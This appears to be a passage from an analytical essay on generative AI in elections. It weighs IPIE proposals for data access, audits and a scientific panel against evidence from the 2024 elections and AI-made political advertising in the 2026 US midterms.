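The objection applies most strongly to removing posts, which neither Howard nor the IPIE recommended as the main remedy in 2023. Himelfarb complained that policymakers had concentrated on "yanking content down". The Free Speech Union itself recommends transparency and counterspeech, and a published correction is a form of counterspeech. It also recommends digital literacy, for which there was less evidence. Valenzuela, who oversaw the 2023 review, said of literacy programmes that "we need more evidence that they work"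 (Herrera, 2023, *A New International Initiative is Taking on Misinformation*).

"Disputed" labels are still open to objection, because someone has to choose which posts get them. They are easier to defend on a faked video, where the question is whether an event took place, than on a scientific theory that may turn out to be right.

### Opening the platforms' data

Howard's complaint that "the well of data is drying up" suggests one remedy, which is for platforms to give researchers records of what they showed to whom. This would not require anyone to rule on what is true. Researchers now mostly count the fakes that someone noticed. With these records, they could count how many people saw a deepfake, check whether the platform's recommendation system promoted it, and look for accounts that acted together.

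*It's the algorithm* shows what researchers can study when they have access to platform data. It draws on nearly half a million observations, collected in collaboration with a web search engine, of people looking at results that included misinformation sites. When the search engine ranked those sites lower, people engaged with them less. This supports Howard's emphasis on distribution, although people use a search engine differently from a social media feed.

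The main objection to sharing platform data is privacy, since data that can reveal manipulation can also reveal what individuals read and believe. Howard especially should take this seriously, because much of *Lie Machines* is about consultants exploiting such records. Platforms can reduce the risk by releasing only totals, or by letting approved researchers work on the data without taking copies. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a way to request data from the largest platforms.

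Access to data remains a problem. In 2024, 77% of the IPIE's respondents were worried about it. In 2025, lack of funding overtook lack of access as the top barrier to research, which may only mean that money had become scarcer. The 2026 launch notice lists both among the things making the field harder to study, and in June 2026 Valenzuela and Herasimenka were still asking for better and faster access.

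### Auditing the systems

An audit goes further than data access because the auditor tests the system directly. An auditor could prompt a voice generator to imitate every candidate in an election and record how often it did so, or set up test accounts and measure how often a recommender showed them known fakes. Howard said in 2023 that without some system for auditing manipulation, AI was "a real risk to public conversation".

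The detailed proposal came from an IPIE panel of 16 experts led by Wendy Chun. In IPIE's *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024), the panel noted that nobody agreed on what to audit, who should audit it or at what stage. Governments checked legal compliance, companies checked business risks and civil society groups looked for harm. The panel also asked for legal protection for academics and journalists who carry out audits. That December, IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a framework under which independent auditors would get full access to models and data, consider effects around the world and publish their findings.

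The panel reported what experts agreed on and did not test whether audits reduce disinformation. Its framework is also very broad, covering the supply chain back to the mining of rare earths. That may be right for AI in general, but it would be slow to apply for anyone worried about an election next month. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that detailed, fixed standards can be unwise and proposes standing boards instead. The IPIE also wanted flexibility, so the disagreement is not large.

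A more serious difficulty is that a propagandist can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, where no auditor can inspect it. Its fakes still have to pass through a platform's recommender, so auditing recommenders seems more useful against election disinformation than auditing generators.

gu-log's *No Standards for AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, had launched AVERI to develop standards for AI audits, and that he and colleagues from 28 institutions had proposed eight principles for them. There was still no standard way to measure risk, so passing an audit could mean quite different things for two companies.

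### A climate panel for information?

Howard argues for a standing panel because scientists who agree can go to regulators "with a united voice". He admitted in 2023 that scientists weren't ready, because the data was poor and it was "really hard to be able to stand by causal claims". For AI-made content, the panel's job is to combine results from scattered experiments, as it did in its 2026 review.

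The comparison with climate science is strained. Climate scientists can measure temperature, while the IPIE's 2023 review said that researchers had no shared definition of misinformation. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of an expert meeting (2024) similarly says that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change and more closely tied to national interests. It concludes that no single institution can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. Howard partly answers this by saying that the IPIE studies infrastructure rather than individual falsehoods. This avoids some political fights, but a finding that a recommender system favours "junk" still depends on how researchers define the term.

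The UN's climate panel also gets its authority partly from governments, which help choose its questions and approve its summaries. The IPIE has no such tie and presents this as a strength. In 2024 it said it already met the need for a climate-style body on AI. The UN still set up its own scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts first met in March 2026, with the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke warns that governments may ignore scientists who cut themselves off from them. He also notes that four of the UN panel's members work mainly for big American technology firms.

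The climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, which would be far too slow for generative AI. The IPIE endorsed labels in 2023 and by 2026 was warning against relying on them alone. It probably could not have changed its advice so quickly if it had needed governments to approve every summary.

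## What the 2024 elections showed

Fifty countries held competitive national elections in 2024, which gave researchers their first large body of evidence on how people use generative AI in campaigns. The IPIE published an analysis of its incident database in May 2025. Inga Trauthig, a research professor at Florida International University, led the work, so the findings are hers and the panel's, not Howard's.

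The researchers went through media reports from around the world, looking for any political use of generative AI, and a scientific panel vetted the results. A GenAI incident could be a cloned voice, a set of social media posts or a tool for targeting voters. For each one, they recorded who had used the AI, how, and what part it reportedly played in the election. They found 215 incidents. The percentages in IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) work out roughly as follows:

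| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with at least one incident | 80% of 50 | 40 |
| Incidents that involved making content | 90% of 215 | 194 |
| No known source | 46% | 99 |
| Made by candidates and parties | 25% | 54 |
| Made by foreign actors | 20% | 43 |
| Made by others | 9% | 19 |
| Described as harmful | 69% | 148 |

About 67 of the 215 cases did not count as harmful, and about 21 did not involve making content, so not all of them were deceptive deepfakes. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) combined two other trackers of the 2024 elections in *The good, the bad, and the obscure* and found that people used AI to inform, campaign and dissent as well as to disinform, defame and impersonate.

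The 69% figure also depends on what journalists choose to cover. They are more likely to report a fake recording of a candidate than a volunteer using a chatbot to translate a leaflet. If journalists were twice as likely to report a harmful use as a harmless one, the real share of harmful uses would be about 52%. Campaigns also have little reason to reveal that they use AI, as the German Council on Foreign Relations found when it tried to count incidents for its *AI Democracy Initiative*, so nobody knows how many cases the media missed.

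The counts also don't measure audiences or votes. A clip watched by ten million people counts as one incident, the same as a clip watched by a few hundred. Trauthig acknowledged in the IPIE's press release that it was still hard to measure the effect of any technology on a particular election. Her main claim was that the use of generative AI in campaigns was no longer theoretical but "observable and global", and the database supports that. She also said that harmful misuse had largely eclipsed the potential benefits in 2024, but a collection of news reports can't show this, because the most useful applications are probably too dull to make the news.

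### Parties or foreign governments?

In 2023 Foreign Press asked Howard which actions by politicians did the most damage. He replied that parties and major candidates were increasingly spending campaign money on advertising "below the radar of elections officials", with no public record. He said "regular politicians and mainstream political parties" were spending significant amounts on new techniques for manipulating voters. His answer was partly based on what experts had told the IPIE, and it was not about AI in particular.

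The database gives him some support. Of the about 116 incidents with a known source, candidates and parties were behind 47% and foreign actors 37%. But the difference is only 11 incidents, and the 99 incidents of unknown origin could easily reverse it, because foreign governments have more reason to hide their involvement than a party that wants people to see its advert.

The comparison also leaves out much of what Howard said. The published figures don't separate mainstream parties from fringe ones, or paid adverts from free posts, and don't show whether anyone reported the spending. Some of the parties' incidents were harmless. Valenzuela said candidates and parties had sometimes used AI to inform and engage voters.

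### Why Simon and Altay saw little cause for panic

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked at the same elections and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on them. Both have ties to Howard's institutions, Altay through the IPIE's 2024 expert survey and Simon as a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute.

Simon and Altay start from how hard it is to persuade voters of anything. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with little effect. In another, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or how people felt about the candidates. If hundreds of professional adverts do so little, a few deepfakes are unlikely to do much more. This argument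 is less reassuring about chatbots that argue with people, which were more persuasive in experiments. Simon and Altay accept that such conversations can change minds, but point out that researchers paid the participants to have them.

Simon and Altay then address six common worries in turn. On the volume of misinformation, they repeat the argument about limited attention that they made with Hugo Mercier in 2023, and add one about reputation. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and a source caught misleading its audience with AI would lose that trust. This seems right for the BBC but doubtful for partisan figures. Simon and Altay say that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more in 2024 than AI did, and plenty of politicians lie without losing their supporters.

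They argue that people judge a video mostly by who shares it rather than by its quality, so a shaky phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a perfect one from a stranger. But a forger can also fake the trusted source. One deepfake from 2024 imitated a news broadcast to allege that Ukraine had tried to assassinate the French president.

Simon and Altay base their case against personalised propaganda partly on how campaigns behave. Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, reported after the 2024 election that most campaign teams had used AI for emails, social media posts and event logistics, and that many staff didn't know how to do more. Simon and Altay add that data on voters is patchy and that many people dislike adverts that seem too personal. The lack of skill explains the limited use of AI in 2024 well, but it is a poor guide to later elections because staff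 can learn.

The fourth worry is that voters will get wrong answers from chatbots. In February 2024 Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton found that five AI models often gave inaccurate answers to questions about the American election. Simon and Altay reply that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and that people cope. But a chatbot can give the same wrong polling date to a whole city, while a mistaken relative misinforms only one family. Their better point was that few people relied on chatbots for news, only 7% in a 2025 survey.

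Simon and Altay found little evidence for the fifth worry, that people will stop believing anything. In a small German experiment, however, people who saw deepfakes trusted all kinds of media less, even after learning that the clips were fake. The last worry is that people will form close relationships with AI companions, which could influence their politics. Simon and Altay answer that even romantic partners seldom change each other's political views much, but they acknowledge that couples tend to agree from the start. We therefore can't infer much from couples about an AI companion whose politics differ from the user's.

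### How much of the misinformation was AI-made?

The counts from 2024 are stronger evidence than any of these analogies. Simon and Altay collected the following figures:

| Place or organisation | What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
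| Meta's platforms | Fact-checked misinformation around elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined.

These figures are compatible with the IPIE's, because a single incident puts a country in the 80%, even if AI made a tiny share of the misinformation there. The measured shares are probably too low, since fakes that fool fact-checkers aren't counted. But even if fact-checkers caught every ordinary falsehood and missed nine out of ten AI-made ones, a measured share of 1% would mean a true share of only about 9%.

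A low share doesn't rule out one damaging forgery. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording went viral. In it, the leading pro-European candidate seemed to be planning electoral fraud. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay point to other explanations for the result, including distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia. Those probably mattered more, but nobody measured the recording's effect.

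Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would be traces in the polls or in turnout. This works for a large effect, but polls often miss by a couple of points for ordinary reasons, so a one-point shift could go unnoticed. They accept this limit and say the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

Simon and Altay (2025) think alarm about AI can itself be harmful. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, an excerpt published by Howard's institute, they warn that people who keep hearing that AI can decide elections may stop trusting the results. They also concede that overreacting might be less harmful than underreacting.

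### The 78 cases

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed every case in *WIRED*'s collection of AI uses around the 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, or 39 of 74 excluding four financial scams. For example, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

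This is compatible with the IPIE's finding that 69% of incidents were harmful, because content can do harm without anyone believing it is real. The non-deceptive cases include deepfake pornography of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and hateful images from far-right parties in Europe.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Their best-known example is the robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message for about $200 an hour. They also note that misinformation in the American election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down video or misleading cuts, seven times as often as AI.

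Those prices show that AI wasn't necessary for the fakes people made in 2024, but it may still have made a difference. Someone who hires an impersonator has to find one who is willing, wait for the recording and trust him to keep quiet. Most of the estimates also cover only one fake at a time. A thousand recordings, each naming a different polling station, would cost $200,000 with actors at $200 each and very little with software. Most of the deceptive cases were single fakes, which may be why AI showed so little advantage by this method. The exceptions include a network of AI-run accounts that promoted a political party in Ghana.

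*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate work from the study of a Russian-linked news site with the same title, offers another explanation for the limited harm from AI in the 2024 elections. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because secret attacks carried legal and reputational risks. If that is right, campaigns could abandon this restraint once they see that they can use deepfakes without being punished.

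### Slower dangers

Samuel Woolley worked with Howard on the early studies of Twitter bots, and Dean Jackson interviewed Howard about propaganda in 2017. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue that with the 2024 elections over, attention should move to longer-term risks. They think efforts to replace political communication with AI could weaken representative democracy. An example would presumably be a politician using software to answer letters that constituents used software to write. They also think AI could concentrate wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remains, and that economic trends in media and technology could starve the remaining sources of reliable news.

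A database of election incidents would not detect any of this. For example, it would not include the closure of a local newspaper whose readers now get its reporting from a chatbot. The concern about concentrated power is close to Howard's concern about platform owners. But these are predictions about slow changes, which makes them hard to test. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems takes a position somewhere in between. In *Brave New Ballot*, it expects more synthetic content in the near future and warns that misuse can damage democracy without changing who wins.

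### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent far more on AI-made adverts in the November 2026 midterms than in 2024. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a video in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seemed to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Another advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America".

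In early October 2026, Franz and Ridout reported $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political adverts in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Later that month the totals reached 220 adverts and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but the numbers come from the Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks political advertising. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, with 90% of the adverts coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

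The multiple is large partly because the starting point is small. If trackers had missed just $950,000 of AI adverts in 2024, the increase would be about 190 times, which is still very large.

The October figures work out at about $620,000 per advert. AI can make a video for almost nothing, so nearly all of this money must have gone on getting people to see the adverts. That fits the argument, made by Howard's critics and supported by his own book, that distribution is the expensive part of propaganda.

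Howard was right when he said in 2023 that mainstream parties would pay for manipulative techniques, at least if a fake video of an opponent counts as one. But researchers could add up the spending, so it was hardly below the radar. Campaigns more often hid their use of AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, and Franz and Ridout blame a patchwork of state laws.

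Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The election results make it very hard to argue that deepfakes decide elections, but they don't show that the adverts had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the adverts.

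Chatbots had also become a bigger source of election information than Simon and Altay described. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about 40% had already received election details in an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Run for Something, on the left, launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests how to change them, while the Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, studied which sources the models cite. Influencing these answers gives propagandists a way to reach voters without buying an advert or building a network of fake accounts.

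Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked popular chatbots about false election claims, such as that voting machines were rigged. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back. But most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the fake themselves, so a voter would be unwise to ask a chatbot whether a suspicious recording is real.
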